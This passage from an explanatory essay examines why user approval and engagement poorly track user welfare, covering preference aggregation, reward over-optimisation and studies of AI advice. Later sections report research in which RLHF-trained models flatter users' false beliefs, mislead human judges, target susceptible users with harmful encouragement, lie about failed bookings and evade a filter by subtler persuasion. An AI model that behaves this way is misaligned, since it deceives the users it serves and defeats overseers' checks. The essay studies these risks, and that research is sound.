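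Lerman also connects functional misalignment to political polarisation and teenagers' mental health, but this part is more speculative. Lerman offers a framework rather than a test, and acknowledges that researchers still dispute how much social media causes poor mental health.

### When a majority outvotes a larger loss

Even if everybody always chose what was best for them, combining their choices could still give the wrong answer. Suppose that, compared with advice to wait, advice to resign leaves 70% of users better off by 1 and 30% worse off by 5. The average effect is

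0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 5 = −0.8

If users vote for whichever answer is better for them, advice to resign wins 70% of comparisons with advice to wait. A Bradley-Terry reward model then scores advice to resign ln(0.7 / 0.3) = 0.85 higher, so training makes it more common even though it is the more harmful answer.

More votes wouldn't help. If 70% gained 5 and 30% lost 1, the average effect would be +3.2, but the votes would be the same. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves more generally that when the data omits something that affects people's choices, no method can always rank options by average utility from comparisons alone.

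They call the missing information hidden context. In their example, a company asks its customers to rate a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of the customers are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. The reward model has no data on anyone's income, so it learns that information about the grant is unhelpful. Most students benefit slightly from not reading about the grant, but some may never find out how they could afford college.

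Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that standard training in this situation ranks answers by their Borda count, a score from an old voting rule. An answer's Borda count is the share of people who prefer it to each alternative, averaged over all the alternatives. This differs from majority rule, as adding a third answer to the career question shows. Suppose 60% of users rank "resign" first, "wait for paying customers" second and "never leave a secure job" last. The other 40% rank "wait" first, "never leave" second and "resign" last.

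| Answer | Against "resign" | Against "wait" | Against "never leave" | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resign | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Wait | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Never leave | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

"Wait" gets the highest score, although 60% of users prefer "resign" to it. If the developer had left "never leave" out of the comparisons, "resign" would have scored higher. An answer's reward can therefore depend on which other answers the developer included, even ones that nobody ranks first.

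In this case the Borda count arguably gives the better result, since everyone finds "wait" at least tolerable. But users can manipulate it. If those who favour "resign" pretend to prefer "never leave" to "wait", the average for "wait" drops to 40% and "resign" wins with 60%. Hired annotators who want to influence a model have the same incentive to misreport what they think.

Pooling can also work well. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that it ranks answers by average utility if people's disagreements follow the same pattern for every answer. This condition may roughly hold when people compare two wordings of an email. It seems much less likely to hold for advice, where a sentence that mildly irritates most readers can be ruinous for a few.

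They also tested hidden context on real data. Anthropic had published a dataset in which raters judged some pairs of answers by how helpful they were and others by how harmless they were. A reward model trained on the mixture has no information about which standard a rater used. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, it scored the harmful answer above the safe one 25% of the time, compared with 4% for a model trained only on the harmlessness judgements. They then trained a model to predict a range of possible scores for each answer, and ranked answers by the low end of the range. This reduced the figure to 13%, and the model remained almost as good at recognising helpful answers.

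The same method could flag advice that divides users, but it can't determine whether the minority is right to object. Giving more weight to strong feelings is also risky, since the people with the most extreme preferences may want something harmful.

Real voters aren't perfectly consistent, and this helps because people who barely care often vote against their own preference, so the vote totals carry some information about how much people care. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, assume that each person chooses according to their own Bradley-Terry model, picking the answer that is better for them more reliably when the difference matters more to them. In the career example, users who would gain 1 from advice to resign would vote for it 73% of the time, and users who would lose 5 would do so only 0.7% of the time. The advice to resign would then get 51% of the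 votes, instead of the 70% it gets when everyone votes consistently. If everyone's choices were noisier, so that each difference counted half as much, it would get 46% and lose.

Pooled choices don't carry enough information to reliably show what users want. Gölz and colleagues measure the resulting loss with a ratio called distortion, which is the best average utility a system could achieve divided by the average utility it actually achieves in the worst case. Suppose people choose an answer worth 1 over an answer worth 0 about 99.3% of the time. If each person provides one comparison, then for any training method there are populations in which users get less than 40% of the average utility they could have had.

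When people's choices are very consistent, the worst-case distortion from standard training is at least about twice the unavoidable minimum. It can be far worse if training has to keep the model close to its original version, as developers normally require. An alternative called Nash Learning from Human Feedback, which looks for a policy that no rival would beat in a vote, has the best possible worst-case guarantee. Typical losses could be much smaller than these worst cases.

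### Quality or taste?

A like could mean that an answer is good, or only that it suited the person who liked it. *A Theory of "Likes"* (Benkert and Schmutzler, 2025) analyses what other people should conclude from a like. In its model, a product can be good or bad in each of two respects. People agree about products that are good in both or bad in both, but disagree about the rest because they care about different things.

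A simplified example about career advice shows how badly pooled behaviour can misreport what users want. Suppose 80% of users mainly want encouragement, 20% mainly want practical detail, and all of them like any answer that has what they mainly want. Of the available answers, 10% have both qualities, 40% are only encouraging, 40% are only practical, and 10% have neither.

If a randomly chosen user likes an answer, the chance that it is encouraging rises from 50% to 84%, but the chance that it is practical falls from 50% to 36%. The like rules out the worthless answers, but it mostly shows that the answer suits the majority. For someone who wants practical detail, the like is evidence against the answer.

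A person who knows their tastes are unusual can make this adjustment, and Benkert and Schmutzler assume that people do. A reward model with no information about who is asking gives the answer the same score for everyone.

Companies can also influence what a positive rating means. Uber tells riders that five stars means the ride went without issues, so five stars doesn't indicate an unusually good driver. In the model, a platform that wants to sell as much as possible generally prefers a low bar for positive ratings, because more products are then recommended. If good products are more common than bad ones and tastes are evenly divided, customers are better off with a high bar, which reserves likes for products everyone would enjoy.

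### Who leaves ratings

Most people never rate anything, and those who do may not be typical. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how AI use can disempower people, draws partly on conversations that Claude users rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. It warns that users may be more likely to give feedback when an answer is notably helpful or notably bad, so it advises against comparing rates in these conversations with rates in ordinary traffic. Trends over time within the rated conversations can still be informative.

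A small difference in response rates can greatly distort the totals. Suppose an answer helps 600 out of 1,000 users and harms 400. If 2% of those it helped press thumbs-up and 0.5% of those it harmed press thumbs-down, the company receives 12 positive ratings and 2 negative ones. The answer's approval rate is then 86%, although it helped only 60% of users. Collecting ratings from a million users instead of a thousand would make the estimate more precise but would not remove this bias.

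There is good reason to expect a gap like this with advice. Users can press thumbs-up as soon as they feel encouraged, but if the advice harms them, they may not find out for months, and they are unlikely to go back and rate the old conversation.

*Can Probabilistic Feedback Drive User Impacts in Online Platforms?* (2024) points out that the amount of feedback an item gets also depends on the type of content and needn't reflect its value. A very useful educational post may get no response, while a controversial one attracts reactions from both people who love it and people who hate it. The platform therefore learns about the two kinds of post at different speeds, and depending on the learning algorithm, this difference alone can change which posts it shows.

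The design of the feedback buttons also limits what users can express. For *Constraining Participation*, Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024) surveyed 526 people in May 2023 about their use of ChatGPT and its feedback features, then analysed the features themselves. They conclude that the interface encourages quick, individual comments on how well the model performed and discourages discussion among users. They also warn that people with limited digital skills or access may be underrepresented. About 78% of their respondents were under 35 and 63% were men, but the survey recruited partly through forums for AI enthusiasts and a paid survey site, so these figures don't describe ChatGPT's users as a whole.

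### Asking Twitter users what they wanted to see

The most direct test of whether engagement matches what users want is an audit of Twitter from February 2023. For *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) recruited 806 US users through an online survey platform. A browser extension collected, and hid from view, the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown each person. The team also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then saw both sets mixed in random order.

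For each tweet, participants answered questions about its politics, the emotions its author expressed and how it made them feel. They also said whether they wanted to see tweets like it on Twitter. Comparing the two sets separates the effect of the ranking from the effect of whom people had chosen to follow, at least in the short term. The table gives the difference the engagement ranking made, in standard deviations.

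| Outcome | Effect of engagement ranking |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by authors | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed by authors of political tweets | +0.75 |
| Hostility towards the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's anger | +0.27 |
| Reader's happiness | +0.12 |
| Reader's view of the other political side | −0.17 |
| Wanting to see such tweets | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such political tweets | −0.18 |

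Readers liked the tweets chosen by Twitter's engagement ranking slightly more overall than those they would have seen in date order, but for political tweets they preferred the ones shown in date order. Twitter's internal experiments had found that people spent more time on the service with the ranking, so usage figures alone would have made it look like a clear improvement.

Milli and colleagues then simulated a different feed. They scored each of the roughly 20 tweets 1 if the user wanted to see more like it, 0 if the user was indifferent and −1 if not. They built the new feed from the ten highest-scoring tweets, breaking ties at random. It had less anger, sadness, anxiety and partisanship than Twitter's ranking, and more happiness.

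Its effect on politics was less encouraging. The new feed was less partisan almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets from the other side. It also had fewer attacks on the reader's own side, but about as many on the other. Compared with Twitter's ranking, it didn't significantly change how readers felt about the two sides. When the team broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, hostility fell sharply and the tilt towards the reader's own side didn't increase.

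The simulation could choose from only about 20 tweets, half of which Twitter had already selected for engagement. A real platform might have found civil tweets from the other side that users would welcome. The participants were also younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users overall. The study measured reactions to single tweets rather than lasting changes. A separate experiment on Facebook and Instagram found that their ranking algorithms had no significant effect on users' polarisation over up to three months.

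A newer audit, *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions in engagement* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), suggests that some kinds of engagement are much better evidence of what users want than others. It studied 715 US users of X in September and October 2024, asking them about their values, such as tradition, caring and security, and using a language model to identify the values expressed in posts.

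People mostly followed accounts that shared their values, with an average correlation of 0.30 between a user's values and those in posts from the accounts they followed. But the values that X's ranking promoted correlated at −0.15 with the user's own. The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a replication the correlation for Republicans was slightly positive.

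The posts that people liked or reposted matched their values fairly well, with correlations from 0.22 to 0.41. The posts they replied to did not (−0.07 for Democrats and 0.06 for Republicans), probably because people often reply to argue. X gives predicted replies a large weight, so Epstein and colleagues suggest that users who argue with posts they dislike then see more of them, though they haven't tested this causally. The evidence about individual engagement is also thin, as it comes from 961 likes, reposts and replies by only 149 people, compared with more than 31,000 recorded views from 1,023 people.

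### The case for trusting behaviour

Economists usually give more weight to what people choose (revealed preference) than to what they say they want (stated preference). This is partly because watching a film takes two hours that the viewer could have spent on something else, whereas saying that you want more documentaries takes almost no effort. People may also give the answer they think the researcher wants, or describe the person they would like to be. A streaming service that relied on surveys could easily end up recommending documentaries that few people watch.

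Behaviour can also be used to estimate the value of a service. Consumer surplus is the difference between what something is worth to a person and what they pay for it. One way to measure it is to offer people real money to give the service up. If someone refuses $10 to go without a free app for a month but accepts $15, the app is worth between $10 and $15 a month to them. A company could measure the value of personalised ranking alone by paying people to switch it off. If users insisted on a substantial sum, a critic who thought the ranking was bad for them would have to explain why they valued it so highly.

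The model of chips and moreish videos gives this argument some support. In the model, the reflective side decides whether to open the app, so a user who keeps coming back must expect to gain something overall. Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that maximising engagement is nearly as good as maximising utility when no content is very moreish and all of it has similar value. Suppose p is never above 0.05, every video is worth between 2.9 and 3.1, and a user would ideally watch about five. Then maximising engagement reduces the user's utility by at most about 1.2 out of a possible 10.

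The most serious objection is probably paternalism, because a developer who discounts some clicks as impulses has to decide which ones. Someone who claims to want economics lectures but watches football every evening may simply like football more. Kleinberg and colleagues note that some people can't stop eating nuts while others have no trouble stopping. Reflective answers aren't always wiser, either. For example, the feed that Twitter users said they wanted included fewer of their political opponents.

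These arguments are weaker for impulsive choices than for deliberate ones. Even a large consumer surplus shows only that people are better off with the service than without it. In the worked example, a user with a p of 0.9 still gains 1 from each visit and would want some compensation for losing the app, but could have gained 10. So the surplus can be positive even if every recent change made the app worse.

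Respecting people's choices also doesn't settle how to combine them. In the vote on whether to resign, every user chose correctly and the reward was still higher for the more harmful answer. Personalisation can help if the system knows what sets the minority apart, such as how much they have saved. Overruling the 30% because of what the other 70% chose is hard to defend as respect for individual choice.

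Revealed preference is also less reliable for advice, because it works best when people know what they are choosing. Someone who has eaten at two restaurants can choose between them from experience, but someone who asks whether to leave their job usually asks because they don't know which option is better, and picking one answer over another doesn't tell them.

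## What happens when a system is optimised for approval

Training amplifies the faults in approval data because it selects for the highest-scoring answers, which tend to include those that people rate too generously. Over-optimisation means optimising a proxy, such as approval, so far that what it stands for stops improving or gets worse. How soon that happens depends mostly on the pattern of the proxy's errors.

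### Picking the best of 16 answers

Suppose a model writes 16 answers to the career question, and a reward model picks the one that users would approve of most. Treat approval as the sum of welfare and palatability, meaning how pleasant the answer is to hear, whatever good it does:

approval = welfare + palatability

Suppose the two parts of approval are independent and each is normally distributed across answers, with mean 0 and variance 1. Approval then has a variance of 2, or a standard deviation of 1.41. The answer with the highest approval out of 16 is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so picking it raises approval by about 2.5 units. Half of the variance in approval comes from welfare, so welfare rises by half as much, about 1.25 units. A judge who could see welfare directly would raise it by 1.77 units.

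Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule for a proxy with independent noise of this kind:

welfare gain = approval gain × Var(welfare) / (Var(welfare) + Var(palatability))

If palatability had a variance of 4 instead of 1, picking the best of 16 would raise approval by 3.95 units and welfare by only 0.79. Approval would rise more than before while welfare rose less, so the size of a rise in approval is a poor guide to how much users benefit.

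In this simple case, more selection always helps. The best of 1,000 answers gains 4.6 units of approval and 2.3 of welfare. If all proxies behaved like this, developers could optimise for approval as hard as they liked and lose only efficiency.

### When the gain disappears or reverses

Normal distributions rarely produce extreme values. Suppose instead that palatability has a heavy tail, meaning that very large values are uncommon but still likely enough to matter. For example, let the chance that an answer's palatability exceeds x be 1/x², for any x above 1. Among 10,000 answers, the most palatable will typically score about 120 and the runner-up about 77, while welfare ranges only from about −4 to 4. Differences in welfare almost never change which answer wins, so the winner is about as good for the user as an answer picked at random.

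Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call the law weak when over-optimising the measure is useless for the true goal, and strong when it is harmful. They prove that the law depends critically on the tail of the distribution of the error between the measure and the goal.

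The usual penalty for drifting from the original model is based on the KL divergence, which is zero if the model gives each answer the same probability as the original did and grows as those probabilities change. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) proves that this penalty doesn't solve the heavy-tail problem, and that the true value gained can still shrink to zero.

A numerical example suggests why. Suppose the reward model gives one bizarre answer a score of 10,000, and training raises that answer's probability from one in a million to one in a thousand. The average score rises by about 10, even though the other 999 answers in every thousand are no better than before. The KL divergence is only about 0.006, compared with 1.8 for picking the best of 16 answers.

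Selecting for approval lowers welfare if pleasing the user conflicts strongly enough with helping them. Suppose the most useful career answers discuss savings and failure rates, so that each extra unit of welfare comes with an average drop of 1.6 units in palatability. If palatability has a standard deviation of 2, picking the answer with the highest approval out of 16 raises approval by 2.4 units and lowers welfare by 0.8. With normal distributions, selecting for approval lowers welfare whenever the average drop in palatability is more than one unit per unit of welfare, and raises welfare when the drop is smaller.

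Approval and welfare may also conflict only at the extremes. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops the assumption that a measure's errors are independent of the goal, and constructs a case where the largest errors occur at low values of the goal. A developer who checked ordinary answers could find that approval and welfare agree well, yet still do harm by selecting the few answers with the highest approval.

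### How far developers can push a reward model

Gao and colleagues measured over-optimisation without paying for a very large number of human judgements. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters and called its scores the "gold" reward. They then trained smaller reward models on its choices, optimised answers against the smaller models, and scored the results with the large one.

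The gold score rose at first and then fell, even as the small model's score kept rising. For best-of-n selection, the gold score followed this curve:

gold gain = d × (α − β × d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, and α and β depend on the reward model. If α is 1 and β is 0.25, picking the best of 6 answers gains about 0.75. The gain peaks at 1 when picking the best of about 150, and falls back to 0.75 when picking the best of 22,000. The researchers fitted the curve to selections from up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

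Independent, normally distributed noise can't produce a fall like this. Gao and colleagues attribute it mainly to answers that move outside the range of the training data. For instance, if longer answers were always better in the data, the reward model may keep rewarding length well after extra length has stopped helping. The stray goodbyes from Meta's assistant look like the same kind of failure. Larger reward models and more data reduced the problem, but a KL penalty only had the same effect as stopping training earlier.

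Some newer methods train the policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found similar over-optimisation curves for these methods, so leaving out the reward model doesn't avoid the problem. Correcting for answer length didn't fix it either, and may have made it worse.

The most recent work is about how much more feedback would help. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, find that the best achievable gain grows roughly in proportion to

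√ min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows. Whichever of the two is smaller sets the limit. A developer who allows too little drift wastes some of the data, and one who allows too much risks over-optimising.

Because the gain depends on the logarithm of M, it grows slowly with extra feedback. If K is not the limit, going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M but raises the gain by only about 41%. Doubling the gain from a thousand comparisons would take a trillion. Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter model as the gold judge and up to 300,000 comparisons. It explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the peak gain when the judge's choices were free of noise, and about 95% to 96% when they were noisy. For the smallest reward model, a plain logarithm fitted about as well. They haven't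 yet tested the formula with human preferences or by training a policy.

Even at their peak, these curves measure only approval, because each gold score came from a model of what raters prefer. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their set-up leaves out any gap between the labels and what people intend. A developer who stopped optimising at the peak would still have a system that told users what they like to hear, if the raters liked hearing it too.

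### Why mild training can look safe

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) increases agreement with a user's false belief. In the ideal case, training multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(βr), where r is the answer's reward and β now stands for the strength of optimisation, and rescales the results to add up to 1. Agreement becomes more common exactly when agreeing answers have a higher average value of e^(βr) than correcting ones.

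This is not the same as having a higher average reward, because the exponential gives great weight to rare high scores. Suppose a user is wrong about their notice period, and 30% of the model's original answers go along with the mistake. Every correction earns a reward of 1. Of the agreeing answers, 95% are clumsy and earn 0, but 5% are so warm and fluent that they earn 4. Agreeing answers then average only 0.2, yet strong training favours them:

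| Strength of optimisation (β) | Share of answers that agree with the mistake |
|---|---|
| 0 | 30% |
| 0.5 | 26% |
| 1 | 37% |
| 2 | 90% |

A developer who tested only the mildest version would conclude that training reduces sycophancy. Comparing average rewards would also be falsely reassuring. The effect also depends on how often the original model agrees, because training has little to amplify if the model almost never does.

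In Shapira and colleagues' experiments, rewards that favoured agreement were common, and behaviour drifted in every configuration they tried. They propose subtracting a penalty for agreement from the reward, just large enough to stop sycophancy from rising above its original level. But they define sycophancy only as agreement with false beliefs, so a developer needs to know when the user is wrong. It is feasible to check a user's claim about a notice period, but much harder to check a prediction such as "my business will succeed".

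### Do human judges fall for it?

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, used human judges. They trained models to write short programs and to answer questions about long stories, giving an argument for each answer. Judges had three minutes to check an answer or ten minutes to check a program, and earned more for judging correctly. Training the models made judges approve their work more often, although the work was hardly more accurate.

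| Task | Rise in approval, in percentage points | Wrong outputs accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story questions, reward model built for the task | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Story questions, general reward model | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models invented evidence before training too, but after training their inventions were more convincing and their arguments more consistent. Their faulty programs became harder to read and more likely to pass the few tests that judges wrote.

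Much of this may come from a flawed set-up. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and report in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that the reward model for the story questions never saw the story. The model being trained saw only a short opening extract, which in about 86% to 88% of cases didn't contain enough information to answer the question. It therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly and could only learn to sound correct.

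When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full stories and switched to a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, and higher reward no longer came with lower accuracy. They re-ran only one of the three settings and didn't repeat the study with human judges. They accept that optimising for people's feedback creates an incentive to mislead those people, but doubt that these experiments show how strongly models respond to that incentive under standard training with hired annotators.

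The flawed set-up may be closer to real advice than the corrected one, because when someone asks whether to quit their job, neither the model nor the rater has the full story. But the evidence is fragile even for the flawed set-up. When Chandna and colleagues again withheld most of the story but kept the newer model, its accuracy stayed close to chance and didn't fall as its reward rose.

### Learning which users to mislead

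Unlike annotators, users often tell a model a lot about themselves before they rate it. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied what a model could learn from this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with a small Llama 3 model that already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. The team then trained it on the best- and worst-rated conversations and repeated the process.

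The simulated users wanted emotional support, help with a booking, advice about a risky choice or a discussion of politics. When bad answers could win approval from all of them, the model began to behave harmfully within a few rounds. It encouraged things that would hurt the user, left out the drawbacks of risky choices and claimed that failed bookings had gone through.

The team then made only some of the users in the emotional-support conversations susceptible. These users' background descriptions suggested that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and they rewarded it for encouraging their harmful wishes. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage their harmful wishes while answering everyone else appropriately.

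A hypothetical example shows why a small minority is enough. Suppose ordinary users rate sound advice 0.8 and harmful encouragement 0.1, while susceptible users rate sound advice 0.3 and harmful encouragement 1.

| Policy | Average rating with 2% susceptible users |
|---|---|
| Sound advice for everyone | 0.790 |
| Harmful encouragement for everyone | 0.118 |
| Harmful encouragement for susceptible users only | 0.804 |

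The targeted policy gets the highest reward, and an A/B test based on ratings would show it as a slight improvement. Personalisation normally gives people different answers because their needs differ, but here the same ability lets the model identify the people who are easiest to get high ratings from.

Williams and colleagues tried to reduce the harm by mixing standard safety examples into the training data. This had little effect, even when the examples made up 75% of the data, but it improved the model's scores on safety benchmarks, which could make a harmful model look safer. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed little change after training on user feedback, and no change when only 2% of users were susceptible.

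Using another language model to remove harmful-looking conversations from the training data worked better, but not reliably. In the booking conversations, this filtering stopped the model from lying about failed bookings, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead. This is harder to detect, because doubts about a trip are sometimes good advice. The model's written reasoning didn't help much with detection, because the model almost always justified harmful replies by appealing to the user's well-being.

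These results show what training can do if some users reward harmful answers, but not how many real users would. Williams and colleagues invented the susceptible users and concede that some of the feedback was unrealistic. They argue that a small minority of such users would be enough for training to produce harmful answers, which is persuasive as long as the model can identify those users.

Later work with simulated audiences found a broader but less dramatic pattern. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users, with instructions to stay truthful. By their count, harmful content increased in nine of ten comparisons. The share of social media posts with disinformation rose from 1.7% to as much as 4.8% for one model but fell from 7.8% to 5.5% for the other, whose posts also became more popular.

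El and Zou describe this as a trade-off between winning and honesty, but their figures only partly support that. In one case, false claims in sales pitches rose from 0.9% to 1.4% while the model's win rate improved by less than a tenth of a percentage point, so dishonesty can apparently increase without winning much approval. El and Zou also showed one trained model's sales pitches to real people, who preferred them to the original model's 56% of the time.

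No safeguard has clearly solved the problem since. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that most training against manipulative outputs has mixed success or requires cumbersome evaluations. It warns that rewarding truthful answers can instead favour deception that is harder to detect, much as the filter did in the booking conversations.

### Changing the user's preferences

A system can also earn more approval by making users easier to please. Suppose a feed shows ten posts per session, and a user with varied interests clicks on five. If the feed shows almost nothing but founder stories for the next ten sessions, the user clicks on only four per session during that time, but gradually loses interest in everything else and then clicks on eight per session.

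Narrowing the user's tastes reduces the feed's clicks by 10 over the first ten sessions, but over 30 sessions it produces 200 clicks instead of 150. A system trained to maximise clicks over 30 sessions therefore has an incentive to change what the user likes without being asked to.

One proposed remedy is to make the system myopic, so that it considers only the user's next response. The example supports this, since the system gains nothing from narrowing the user's interests within a single session. But *Estimating and Penalizing Preference Shift in Recommender Systems* (2021) argues that myopic systems can still change preferences in undesirable ways. A feed may show a founder story each time because that is the story most likely to be clicked next, and so narrow the user's interests without planning to.

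Optimising for immediate approval also makes a system less capable, because the system gets little reward for asking questions that help only later.

The 2021 paper instead proposes estimating how a recommender would change people before releasing it. Developers train a model on past interactions to predict how users behave over time, which implicitly includes how their preferences change. They can then simulate users' responses to a new policy. They also define a set of "safe" policies whose effects they consider acceptable, and penalise the new policy if its effects differ too much from those. In the paper's experiments, recommenders trained this way avoided manipulative behaviour, such as making users more predictable, and still generated engagement.

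The method depends on accurate predictions and a good choice of safe policies. The predictions are based on data from users of older recommenders, so they may be least reliable for a policy that does something new. People also disagree about which changes are good. For example, many parents would welcome a feed that made their teenager more interested in mathematics, but the teenager might not.

It is unclear how much today's training methods exploit this incentive. Williams and colleagues rewarded their model over up to ten steps of a conversation and found no significant increase in harm compared with one or two. Training over more steps was unstable, so they suspect the method was too weak to find long-term strategies. They expect better methods to make manipulation more effective.

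### When use becomes a habit

Kleinberg and colleagues' account of moreish videos assumed that watching today doesn't affect what people want tomorrow. Livella, Bolis and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Problematic Social Media Use through Paired Recommender Systems with Contrasting Objectives*, simulate users who form habits. Each user's choices combine a plan for the long term with a habit learned from past rewards:

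value of an action = β × planned value + (1 − β) × habitual value

This β is the weight the user gives to planning. Suppose leaving the app has a value of 5 under planning and 2 under habit, while staying has a value of 1 under planning and 4 under habit. A user with a β of 0.5 values leaving at 3.5 and staying at 2.5, and so leaves. A user with a β of 0.3 values leaving at 2.9 and staying at 3.1, and so stays, despite knowing just as well that leaving is better.

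In the simulation, short visits can turn into long ones with harmful after-effects. When the recommender maximised engagement, most users who found the majority of content addictive fell into compulsive use, while those who found little of it addictive gradually left. Few settled into moderate use, which many people presumably want. A company maximising engagement would see both the heavy use and the departures in its data.

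Livella and colleagues' remedy pairs two modules with opposing rewards. One gains a point when the user accepts a recommendation and loses one when the user rejects it. The other gains a point when the user avoids content and loses one when use goes on too long. This encouraged moderate use at first, but many simulated users eventually left altogether, an outcome few companies would accept. Updating both modules after every interaction made moderate use more stable and greatly reduced compulsive use, while keeping users engaged.

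The users here are very simple, and the programmers decided which states were healthy. A real platform would have to decide when a session has become too long, and that may differ between someone avoiding work and someone recovering from surgery.

### What creators produce for the reward

A recommender's reward also affects the content available to recommend. Authors on X already write posts to extract replies, but creators can also respond by putting in less effort, which is harder to see.

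*Incentivizing High-Quality Content in Online Recommender Systems* (Hu, Jagadeesan and colleagues, 2026) models creators who compete for recommendations. The platform recommends one creator at a time, favouring those whose past content was better for users. Each recommendation adds 1 to a creator's payoff, but effort reduces that payoff immediately, and creators value rewards less the later they arrive.

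The platform's learning rate determines how much one more good post improves a creator's chances. In standard online learning, in which the system updates as data arrives, this rate typically shrinks over time so that recommendations settle down. Hu and colleagues prove that creators' effort then shrinks towards zero. If the cost is the square of the effort, and the end of the process is far off, the limit is roughly:

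effort ≤ learning rate × δ / (1 − δ)

Here δ is how much a creator values a reward one step later compared with one now. If δ is 0.9 and the learning rate is 1/√t at step t, effort can be at most 0.9 at step 100, 0.09 at step 10,000 and 0.009 at step 1,000,000. By the later steps, a good post takes as much work to make as before but barely changes the creator's future recommendations.

The proposed correction is to stop recommending any creator whose content falls below a set standard. With ten similar creators, each has a one-in-ten chance of the next recommendation, and that chance is worth 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 now. An effort of 0.3 reduces a creator's payoff by 0.09, so creators will keep meeting a standard just below 0.3. If the platform sets the standard higher, they do better by making no effort and accepting removal.

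Competition keeps this standard low, because ten creators split the same audience. If one creator received every recommendation, the standard could rise to nearly 0.95. Hu and colleagues therefore also propose an algorithm that can direct creators to specialise in different groups of users. Each creator then has a more secure audience and more reason to make good content for it.

The proofs for the correction require the platform to observe the quality of all content after each step, including content it didn't recommend. Extending the correction to platforms that learn only from what they recommend remains an open problem. The model also defines quality as the user's actual benefit. A platform that judged quality by approval instead could remove creators whose posts are useful but unwelcome.

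## How far approval and welfare come apart in studies of AI advice

Experiments with simulated users can show that training on approval may produce harmful advice, but not how real people fare with the assistants they already use. Several research teams have studied real users directly. A British trial tracked people's well-being for a few weeks after they got advice, two teams varied how much a chatbot agreed with its users, and a study of Claude compared users' ratings with signs that a conversation had gone wrong.

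### Following advice without feeling better

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by researchers mostly from the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. The 2,302 participants were a representative sample of UK residents. Each person chose a topic (health, careers or relationships), answered some questions about it, and then talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes.

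The team randomly assigned participants to nine conditions. Eight covered every combination of three settings: whether the model had extra safety instructions, whether it aimed for concrete actions, and whether it could use what participants had disclosed about themselves. In the ninth, the control, participants talked to GPT-4o about their hobbies or interests. About 95% of participants came back two to three weeks later.

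At that point, 75.6% of those who had discussed a personal problem said they had followed the advice. In the control group, 59.5% said the same, because GPT-4o gives plenty of suggestions even in conversations about hobbies. People were slightly more likely to follow personal advice if the model had their personal information (77.7% against 73.6%).

The seriousness of a problem did little to deter people from following the advice. Among participants with the most severe problems, 62% said they had followed it, and people were about as likely to follow more consequential or less reversible advice as trivial advice. However, few of the problems were grave, and all these figures are self-reported.

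The team combined ten questionnaires on topics such as mood, anxiety, depression and general well-being into a single welfare score. Right after the conversation, the people who got personal advice scored 0.09 lower than the hobby group. By the follow-up they scored only 0.02 lower, with a 95% interval for the difference from −0.07 to 0.04. The hobby conversation had given the control group a brief lift, so the early gap doesn't show that talking about a problem left people worse off than before. If the score has a standard deviation near 1, as such scores usually do, the later interval rules out all but a very small average advantage for personal advice over a chat about hobbies.

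Participants who followed the personal advice ended up 0.11 better off than those who didn't. In the hobby group, the same gap was 0.17, so the benefit doesn't seem to come from good advice about personal problems. A developer with data only on advice-seekers might take the 0.11 gap as proof that the advice worked.

Motivation alone could produce this pattern. Suppose half of users are determined to change their lives and improve by 2 points whatever they are told, and 90% of them follow the advice. The other half don't improve, and 50% of them follow it. Followers then improve by 1.29 points on average and non-followers by 0.33, even though the advice did nothing. A reward based on adherence would credit the advice for the users' determination. Luettgau and colleagues suggest this explanation, and add that some people may be inclined to report both following advice and feeling better.

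Asking people whether the advice had helped didn't solve the problem. People who followed the advice rated its effect on how they felt about one point higher on a five-point scale than those who didn't. This difference was the same for people given advice about their health, work or relationships as for people given suggestions about their hobbies, and on average the two groups thought they had been helped equally.

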